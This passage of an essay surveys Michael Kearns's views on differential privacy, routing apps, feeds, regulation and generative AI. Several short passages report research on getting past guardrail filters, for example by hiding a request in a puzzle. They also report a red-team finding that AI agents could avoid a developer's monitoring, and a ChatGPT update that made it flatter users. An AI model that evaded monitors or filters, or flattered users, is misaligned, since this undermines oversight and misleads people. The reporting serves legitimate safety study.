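The federal government has since abandoned the method. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on 4 June, bans all added noise in the Bureau's statistics. It makes coarsening the preferred protection and allows the Bureau to withhold figures only as a last resort. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban responds to concerns that noise made statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. The ban also covers swapping, so the Bureau cannot return to its 2010 method. Johnson and Bowen's *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* compares the new rules to those of the 1980 Census.

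The Bureau must now rely on the kind of technique that Kearns said could not be fixed. He was talking about individual records and the Bureau mostly publishes tables, but exact tables have a similar weakness. If one table covers a town and another covers the same town without one house, subtracting one from the other gives that household's answers. To prevent this, the Bureau has to publish less. The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines argued in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that banning a tool does not remove the trade-off. Beth Jarosz warned in Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) that the Bureau might be unable to publish any data on rural communities. If she is right, the ban will do the most damage in those communities, where noise had distorted the figures most.

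The published 2020 data stay as they are. The Bureau plans to release trial data for the 2030 Census in mid-2027 and to move its large yearly survey, the American Community Survey, fully to the new rules by 2029. The Association of Public Data Users reports in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026) that the survey has been delayed indefinitely. A lawsuit has also challenged the 2020 count, partly over differential privacy. According to Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*, a federal court dismissed the suit in February 2026 as too late, and dismissed a second version in July because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue. The plaintiffs have appealed to the Supreme Court, and the government is asking the Court to affirm the dismissal.

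The census showed that a government could use differential privacy on a national scale and publish usable figures. The Bureau kept the figures accurate by choosing a very weak privacy guarantee, and even then it did not persuade the politicians it answers to.

### Private language models

Kearns told Fridman that he had first expected differential privacy to be too restrictive to use, and that the field's great success was to show that pretty much all of statistics and machine learning could be done privately. The usual method for training neural networks privately keeps any single training example from having much influence on the result. At each step, the program works out how each example would adjust the model, shrinks any adjustment that exceeds a set size, adds the adjustments together and then adds noise.

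In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) at Google used this method to train a language model with one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) from scratch. The model was then the largest privately trained one whose parameters anyone could download. Its privacy guarantee is an ε of at most 2 for each passage of 1,024 tokens, or word fragments. To test for memorisation, the team gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages and checked whether it produced the next 50. They detected no memorised text, whereas every earlier non-private model in the same family had memorised some.

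Private training made VaultGemma much less capable. On a test of general knowledge, it scored 11 per cent, while a non-private Google model of the same size scored 40. The team estimates that private training produces models about as good as non-private ones from five years earlier. It also needs very large batches of examples to reduce the effect of the noise, and VaultGemma used more than 500,000 passages in each of 100,000 training steps. The privacy guarantee applies to each passage rather than each person. A document could appear in the training data up to seven times, and somebody whose details appear in many passages gets correspondingly less protection.

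Taking an ordinary model and applying private training only to a smaller, sensitive data set takes less computation. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) does this with a model that completes programmers' code. Sinha and colleagues warn that this approach leaves the original training data exposed. Private training also makes the model less accurate about what it has just learned. Ramesh and colleagues trained a six-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 355 on science and AI chosen because they were new to the model, then had it write articles on the same 355 topics. On AI topics, 37.7 per cent of its factual claims were correct after training without privacy, 33.8 per cent at ε = 16 and 31.6 per cent at ε = 8. The model had scored 32.9 per cent before this training, so at ε = 8 it had apparently learned nothing useful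 about those topics. On science topics the loss was smaller, from 56.1 to 53.5 per cent.

The private model filled gaps with false facts rather than just leaving out the rare ones. That is a serious problem in medicine, where privacy and accuracy both matter most. Kearns was right that private versions of the standard methods exist, but for language models they still have major drawbacks.

### Queries that need an exact answer

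All these uses involve learning something general from many people's data. Kearns pointed out to Fridman that a search engine is different. If he types "mountain biking" into Google, he wants results on mountain biking, so he does not want noise added to his query. Differential privacy offers little here, because the answer is supposed to depend on one person's input.

The closest thing to a solution Kearns knew of was a browser plug-in from a New York University project led by Helen Nissenbaum. It hides each real search among irrelevant ones, perhaps 999 of them. He found the idea interesting but noted that it does not provide differential privacy. The same problem now applies to chatbots, whose users often type in medical or legal details to get advice that depends on those details. Training a chatbot privately protects the people in its training data but does not hide a user's question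 from the company that answers it.

Kearns was nevertheless optimistic in 2019 that people would gain more control over their data, given some legal pressure on companies. He thought people might even be paid for their data, and that patients with rare diseases might earn more because researchers need their records most. He added that if this went far enough, it would upend the advertising model that pays for most of the internet.

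### Driving apps

Kearns also argued that apps can serve each user well and still leave everyone worse off. His clearest example is navigation apps such as Google Maps and Waze, which find each driver the fastest route given what all the other drivers are doing. Together they push traffic towards an equilibrium, where no driver can gain by changing route alone.

At the Carnegie Council Kearns mentioned a simple case in which this selfish routing raises total driving time by 33 per cent. The standard example with that result has two roads between the same two towns. One always takes 60 minutes. The other takes 60*x* minutes, where *x* is the share of drivers who use it. As long as anyone is on the first road, the second is faster, so drivers keep switching until all of them are on it and the trip takes everyone 60 minutes. If a planner sets the share instead, the average time is

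60*x*² + 60(1 − *x*)

which is lowest at *x* = ½. Half the drivers then take 30 minutes and half take 60, an average of 45, and 60 is a third more than 45.

Nobody is worse off under the planner's split, but half the drivers gain nothing from it, and each of them could save almost 30 minutes by switching roads. An app could send each driver down the slow road every other day. It would then have to keep its users from leaving for a rival app that always showed them the fastest route.

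Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in *How Bad Is Selfish Routing?* (2002) that a third is also the most that selfish routing can add when travel times rise in a straight line with traffic. It can in principle add more on real roads, where times rise more steeply as traffic builds up. Youn, Gastner and Jeong simulated the road networks of Boston, London and New York in *Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (2008) and found losses of up to about 30 per cent at the worst traffic levels.

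Kearns introduced the point as a claim that the apps themselves make traffic worse, but none of this shows that they do. The calculation compares the equilibrium with a perfect plan, when the realistic alternative is drivers without apps. In the two-road example, drivers who knew nothing and tossed a coin would happen to reach the ideal 45 minutes. On a real network, uninformed drivers also get stuck behind accidents they could have driven around. Kearns's real-world example is New York's closing of much of Times Square to cars. It shows that drivers adapt when a road closes, but it happened in 2009, before most of them used such apps.

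### News feeds

Kearns applied the same reasoning to social media. A feed that learns what each user likes will show them political news they already agree with. Each user is more engaged, but society may end up less tolerant of opposing views. He proposed a slider that would let users ask for more content they might disagree with. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that this needed no new science, because a model that predicts what people will like also predicts what they will dislike. He accepted that moving away from engagement could cost the companies revenue, and he did not claim that the benefit to society would be immediately obvious.

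The analogy with driving is loose. Each extra car measurably slows the others, but it is much less clear that one person's agreeable feed harms anybody else. The first large test found little sign of harm even to the person reading it. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 23,377 users, run with Facebook's owner, Meta, during the 2020 US election. For three months, the researchers reduced content from like-minded sources from 54 to 36 per cent of what the treated users saw. The reduction had no measurable effect on eight sets of attitudes, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims, and the researchers could rule out all but small effects.

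This is strong evidence against the idea that a more varied feed will quickly make an individual more tolerant. It is weaker evidence against Kearns's claim about equilibrium, because the treated users were scattered among millions whose feeds stayed the same. If the damage comes from the combined effect of everyone's feeds on what politicians and newspapers learn to produce, researchers would have to change the feeds of whole communities to detect it.

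More recent experiments suggest that the tone of political posts matters more than which side they come from. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 X users before the 2024 US election. For ten days, a browser extension moved posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down their feeds. Users who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and users who saw more felt about 2 points colder. The effect is small, but so was the change to the feed. A slider that brought in the other side's angriest posts could easily make users feel colder towards that side.

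Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues found in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) that an algorithmic feed can also have effects that users cannot undo by switching it off. In 2023 they assigned nearly 5,000 American users to either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became about 5 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime. Switching to the chronological feed had no comparable effect, apparently because the algorithm had already led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing. Neither switch affected hostility between the parties.

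Kearns's slider also depends on people choosing to move it towards disagreement. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked about 800 Twitter users to rate posts. Twitter's algorithm amplified posts attacking the other side, although users did not prefer the political posts it picked. When the researchers ranked posts by what users said they wanted to see, the feed became less angry but also showed users fewer posts from their political opponents.

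## Regulation, generative AI and the future of AI

Most of the researchers who tested X's feed had no access to the company's systems, so they recruited users and recorded what appeared on their screens. Kearns wants government regulators to do this kind of testing with access to companies' systems. In November 2019, he asked his Carnegie Council audience to imagine that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, could examine the systems, data and algorithms of a company such as Facebook and find misdeeds before they did widespread damage.

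In the April 2024 interview with Penn Engineering, Kearns still said the first step should be to "try to fix the problem in the technology itself" rather than wait for harm and go to court. But he doesn't expect companies to do this unprompted. At Brookings in January 2020, a computer scientist and psychotherapist in the audience suggested binding ethical codes for engineers, like those for therapists. Kearns said this could do no harm, but that discriminatory models were "corporate problems". He said the law should oblige companies to test their models for bias and remove it: "you have to force them to look at it".

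### Finding harm before it spreads

Kearns and Roth set out the proposal most fully in *Ethical algorithm design should guide technology regulation*, published by Brookings around the time of that event. Their example of what goes wrong was the FTC's $5 billion fine against Facebook for privacy violations. Newspapers, not the FTC, had discovered that Facebook broke its 2011 agreement with the agency. The new settlement again relied on committees and procedures, with almost no technical means of checking whether Facebook had changed.

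Under their proposal, a regulator would send test cases to a company's model and compare the results. In 2019, for example, some customers complained that Apple's new credit card gave women lower limits than men. A regulator could investigate such a complaint without reading any code by submitting pairs of applications that were identical except for sex.

Test cases alone cannot measure false rejections, the harm Kearns usually starts from, because an invented applicant never repays or defaults. The regulator needs the lender's records of real borrowers to measure them. It would need about 3,800 creditworthy applicants from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between false rejection rates of 10 and 12 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. This favours the internal access Kearns described at the Carnegie Council.

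The Apple Card case shows what regulators can learn from such access. Roth said at Brookings that New York regulators had told him and Kearns that many lenders never check for sex discrimination, even though they have the data, because anything they found could come out in a lawsuit. The New York State Department of Financial Services did check, and reported in its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) that it had analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants and found no unlawful discrimination against women. But the inquiry began with complaints on social media and took more than a year, so it did not provide the early warning Kearns wants.

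### Trade secrets and other objections

Companies usually object that opening their models to inspection would give away their intellectual property. Kearns told the Carnegie Council that he didn't "really buy" this. In the Brookings essay, he and Roth partly accepted the objection, arguing that if everyone had access, competitors could copy Google's search algorithm and advertisers could manipulate it, so only regulators should have access, and only for legal purposes. American financial regulators already see trading records detailed enough to reveal a hedge fund's strategy, but they are not allowed to use them to start a rival fund.

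The comparison with finance supports regulators' access to data better than their access to algorithms. In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, one of the regulators Kearns and Roth mention, proposed a rule that would have let it inspect trading firms' source code without a subpoena. The industry opposed it, and the agency withdrew the proposal in 2020.

More recently, Kearns has endorsed a more open approach in general terms. In The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Chief AI scientist at Meta visits Penn for AI Month fireside chat* (2025), he said he "can't disagree" with Yann LeCun's call for open-source models and a choice of AI systems. Anyone can test a model whose parameters are public, including the competitors and manipulators whom he and Roth had wanted to keep out.

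A bigger obstacle to their proposal may be that few people at the regulatory agencies have training in computer science or AI, which Kearns and Roth admitted would have to change. The law can also be an obstacle. Drawing on his experience of competition cases, Kearns said at Brookings that when a technology company buys a start-up, regulators must decide which market the start-up belongs to and how mature that market is. A buyer like Google, he said, would be thinking about how to combine the start-up's data with data from Gmail, search and Maps.

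Kearns's own evidence partly supports the case against leaving fairness to companies, since lenders who fear lawsuits have a reason not to check their models for bias. A company that audits itself can also choose a definition of fairness that it already meets. The makers of COMPAS, for example, could truthfully report that their risk scores were equally reliable for both races. *The incompatible incentives of private sector AI* (Slee, 2019) compares technology companies that advertise their values with Nike, which used an empowering slogan to sell shoes made in sweatshops. Campaigns against companies like Nike led to fair trade labels and other certification by independent bodies.

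### Who can inspect companies now

The European Union has gone furthest towards what Kearns proposed. Under its Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission can demand data and explanations of how their algorithms work, and approved researchers can request internal data to study risks to society. A company can ask the authorities to amend a researcher's request if it would expose trade secrets. It can also remove confidential passages from the published audit, but regulators receive the full version. This approach is close to Kearns and Roth's answer on trade secrets.

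The EU's AI Act also gives regulators powers over AI models themselves. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and demand access to them, including their source code. National authorities will also be able to examine the training data of high-risk systems, which include Kearns's standard example, the lending model. But the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

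The FTC can order companies to hand over information, but it has no standing access to their systems. In the United States, the closest thing to Kearns's proposal for AI developers is voluntary. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. It likened them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

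This kind of access does help researchers find problems early. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported that two researchers spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents and found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. But when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR's staff had seen that evidence, but they depend on what they can publish because they cannot order Anthropic to change anything, whereas a regulator could keep the evidence confidential and still impose a fine.

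### From lending models to chatbots

Kearns has been an Amazon Scholar since June 2020. When he joined, he told Amazon Science that he hoped to work on fairness and privacy in the company's products and to take part in its dealings with regulators. Amazon published his main essay on generative AI, and its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sponsored his podcast interview on the subject, TWIML's *Responsible AI in the Generative Era with Michael Kearns*.

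Kearns still assigned his May 2023 essay, *Responsible AI in the generative era*, in the first week of his 2026 course, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Ethical Algorithm Design CIS 4230/5230*. The essay begins with his lending model, which makes one kind of prediction, so a designer can define, measure and limit false rejections. A language model instead repeatedly estimates how likely each possible next word is and picks one, and it can produce text about anything.

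Kearns gave the example of a story that begins with a Dr. Hanson studying a patient's chart. A fair model might continue with "he" and "she" equally often. But the same rule would then be needed for nurses, pilots and carpenters, and it would be wrong if Dr. Hanson had a beard or the story was about a player in the women's basketball league. A model might also write about women in a very slightly more negative tone than about men, which is much harder to detect.

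Later research supports him. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), Angelina Wang and colleagues tested ten language models on 16,000 questions about when to treat groups differently. They found that existing methods of reducing bias could backfire, because a model that learns to ignore group differences may do so even where they matter.

Kearns proposed defining harm separately for each use of a language model. He told Penn Engineering in 2024 that he would accept no toxic language from a model that wrote bedtime stories but would probably accept much more from one that helped with literary fiction. A bank that used a model for lending could test it for false rejections.

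Such tests must closely resemble real use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks had language models screen job applicants. Simple anti-bias instructions worked in simple tests, but when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company description and an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent, in favour of black and female candidates.

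The developer of a model often can't run these tests, because its customers decide how to use the model. In *Responsible AI in the Wild*, Roth and Kearns (2023) wrote that the definitions and algorithms they brought to AWS turned out to be "only one component" of the work there. They also encountered practical problems they had not known about, including "last mile" effects with customers and users.

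Kearns expected this to get easier. In the 2023 essay, he suggested that the greatest defence might come from people settling on more specialised uses. Businesses have developed many such uses, but the most popular product is still a general-purpose one. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues found that more than 70 per cent of messages were unrelated to work, and that people used the same assistant for practical advice, information and writing. Its developer has to set rules that cover both bedtime stories and literary fiction.

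### A training goal that no longer fits

Testing happens after training, whereas Kearns's original method adds a constraint to the training objective. In 2024 he said that ChatGPT solved a precise problem, predicting the next word, but that there was "a big gap" between this objective and the reasons people were interested in ChatGPT. Limiting a model's errors in predicting words would not stop it from giving bad medical advice.

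This description left out a stage that was already part of ChatGPT's training, in which people compared answers and the model learned to produce the kind they preferred. That stage narrows the gap but doesn't close it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, and that this had probably contributed to the problem. The gap is much smaller in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer, so developers can train a model to be correct.

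### Guardrail models

Since developers cannot write every norm into the objective, they often add a guardrail model, which screens users' prompts and the main model's replies and sometimes intervenes. Kearns called this "a natural approach" to toxic content in 2023. In the 2024 interview he called it "a step backward scientifically", but attributed this to the greater power of the technology. The two remarks are compatible. With a lending model, he could set a limit on unfairness and use a Pareto curve to see how much accuracy would be lost. A guardrail leaves the main model unchanged and has to recognise bad content from the examples it was trained on.

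Guardrails can nevertheless work well. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested a model with 10,000 prompts designed to extract dangerous information. Guardrails cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. They also increased computation by about 24 per cent and made the model refuse slightly more harmless requests. In a public contest soon afterwards, four participants got past all eight levels.

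Other defences have done worse. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, tailored attacks to 12 published defences, some of them guardrail models, and beat most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), by Ball, Gluch and colleagues, proved under cryptographic assumptions that for some models, no filter much faster than the model can catch every harmful prompt. An attacker can hide a request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not. Kearns's criticism therefore holds up, because although guardrails prevent a lot of harm, nobody can yet offer the kind of guarantee for them that he had for a lending model.

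One idea in the 2023 essay was as precise as his earlier work. To mark text as AI-generated, a developer can secretly divide the possible next words into a green list and a red list, each with about half the probability, and have the model choose only green words. The chance that someone who doesn't know the lists would write ten green words in a row is (½)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. That is too high to justify accusing a student of cheating, but for 50 words the chance is less than one in a quadrillion. The method works only if the developer takes part, and changing a few words would break the all-green pattern.

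### Decisions to keep from algorithms

Kearns thinks that some tasks should perhaps stay with people, however good the algorithm is. At the Carnegie Council in 2019, a member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots asked him about autonomous weapons. He said that even if an algorithm could carry out perfectly targeted drone strikes with no other casualties, we might not want it to, because "only a human being can accept the moral agency or responsibility" for killing someone. He had taken the idea from Michael Sandel's *What Money Can't Buy*, which argues that putting some things up for sale changes their nature. Kearns thought one could often replace "markets" with "algorithms" in that argument.

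A drawback of this position is that if the algorithm made fewer mistakes than soldiers, not using it would lead to more civilian deaths. Kearns accepted that it might be much better than people and still wanted to "tread extremely carefully". His argument is also weaker if the commander who deploys the weapon can take responsibility for what it does, as commanders already do for missiles. It is stronger when nobody can predict whom the weapon will attack, a problem he had raised about learned models in general.

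### Wall Street and general intelligence

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in November 2019, Fridman asked Kearns what role algorithms would have in finance. Kearns was then leading applied research at Morgan Stanley's AI centre, as the Carnegie Council podcast noted a fortnight later. He said algorithms had first taken over tasks at which computers are obviously better, such as splitting a huge order for Apple shares into small trades to avoid moving the price. He said they also did well at predicting prices from a few seconds to a few days ahead. But someone who holds shares for 10 or 20 years needs views on recessions, politics and wars, and he thought such investors were "pretty safe for a while".

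Language models have since weakened part of Kearns's reasoning, because they can process more news, company reports and political analysis than any investor can. It is hard to test whether they can pick shares for the next 20 years, because a model asked to choose investments as of 2010 has already been trained on text about which companies succeeded.

In the same interview, Kearns said he did not think the field was "notably closer to general artificial intelligence" than when he started his career. He considered the recent successes real but confined to "a pretty narrow set of tasks". That view was common at the time but has not held up well. Two weeks before the episode came out, OpenAI had released the full version of GPT-2, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT.

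### AI in mathematics

Kearns's own research now gives him reason to see things differently. In Amazon Science's *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research* (March 2026), he and Roth said that they had used AI agents the previous summer to write a 50-page paper in three weeks instead of the usual months. The paper concerned a network of learning programs, each of which has access to only some of the features in a shared data set.

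They told the AI that if the programs in a long enough chain together have access to all the features, some program in the chain should come close to the best linear model that uses every feature. They also suggested a rough proof. Error can only fall along the chain, and it cannot fall below zero, so a long chain must contain a long stretch where it barely falls. In that stretch, the programs have little left to learn from one another's features. The AI turned this sketch into definitions, theorems and proofs. It also proved a minor result that neither of them had known, which simplified their argument.

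For that paper, Kearns and Roth already had the outline of the proofs. They wrote that in later papers the AI contributed ideas that were crucial to the results. They compared it to "a smart, broadly educated but occasionally error-prone colleague". It kept suggesting that they return to a task after they had told it the task was finished. It could also write complex code quickly and then spend hours failing to print a simple counter.

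They estimated that about three-quarters of its proofs were correct. An expert can often find the mistake and have the AI correct it. But if a paper depended on five such proofs and nobody checked them, the chance that all five were right would be less than a quarter, assuming the errors were independent. AI mathematics has since advanced very quickly. In the summer of 2026, an AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about polynomials, as The Algorithmic Bridge reported. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the computer-checkable proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

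In the essay, Kearns and Roth worried mainly about people and did not return to the 2019 remark about general intelligence. Doctoral students spend years struggling with proofs, which teaches them to judge which problems and methods are promising, and AI now removes much of that struggle. Kearns and Roth suggested making students write some papers "the old-fashioned way", much as children learn arithmetic without calculators, and perhaps teaching them to use AI separately. But a student who writes papers without AI will publish more slowly than competitors who use it.

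They were also concerned about peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper before publication. They saw its main purpose as directing researchers' limited attention to the most promising work. AI makes it easy to produce papers that look polished but are wrong or uninteresting, and submissions to machine-learning conferences, already in the tens of thousands, have multiplied. They proposed automated checks of correctness so that reviewers could concentrate on what a result teaches and whether it is useful. Computer-checked proofs make such checks much more practical. But reviewers will then face many more correct papers, and will still have to decide which are worth reading.
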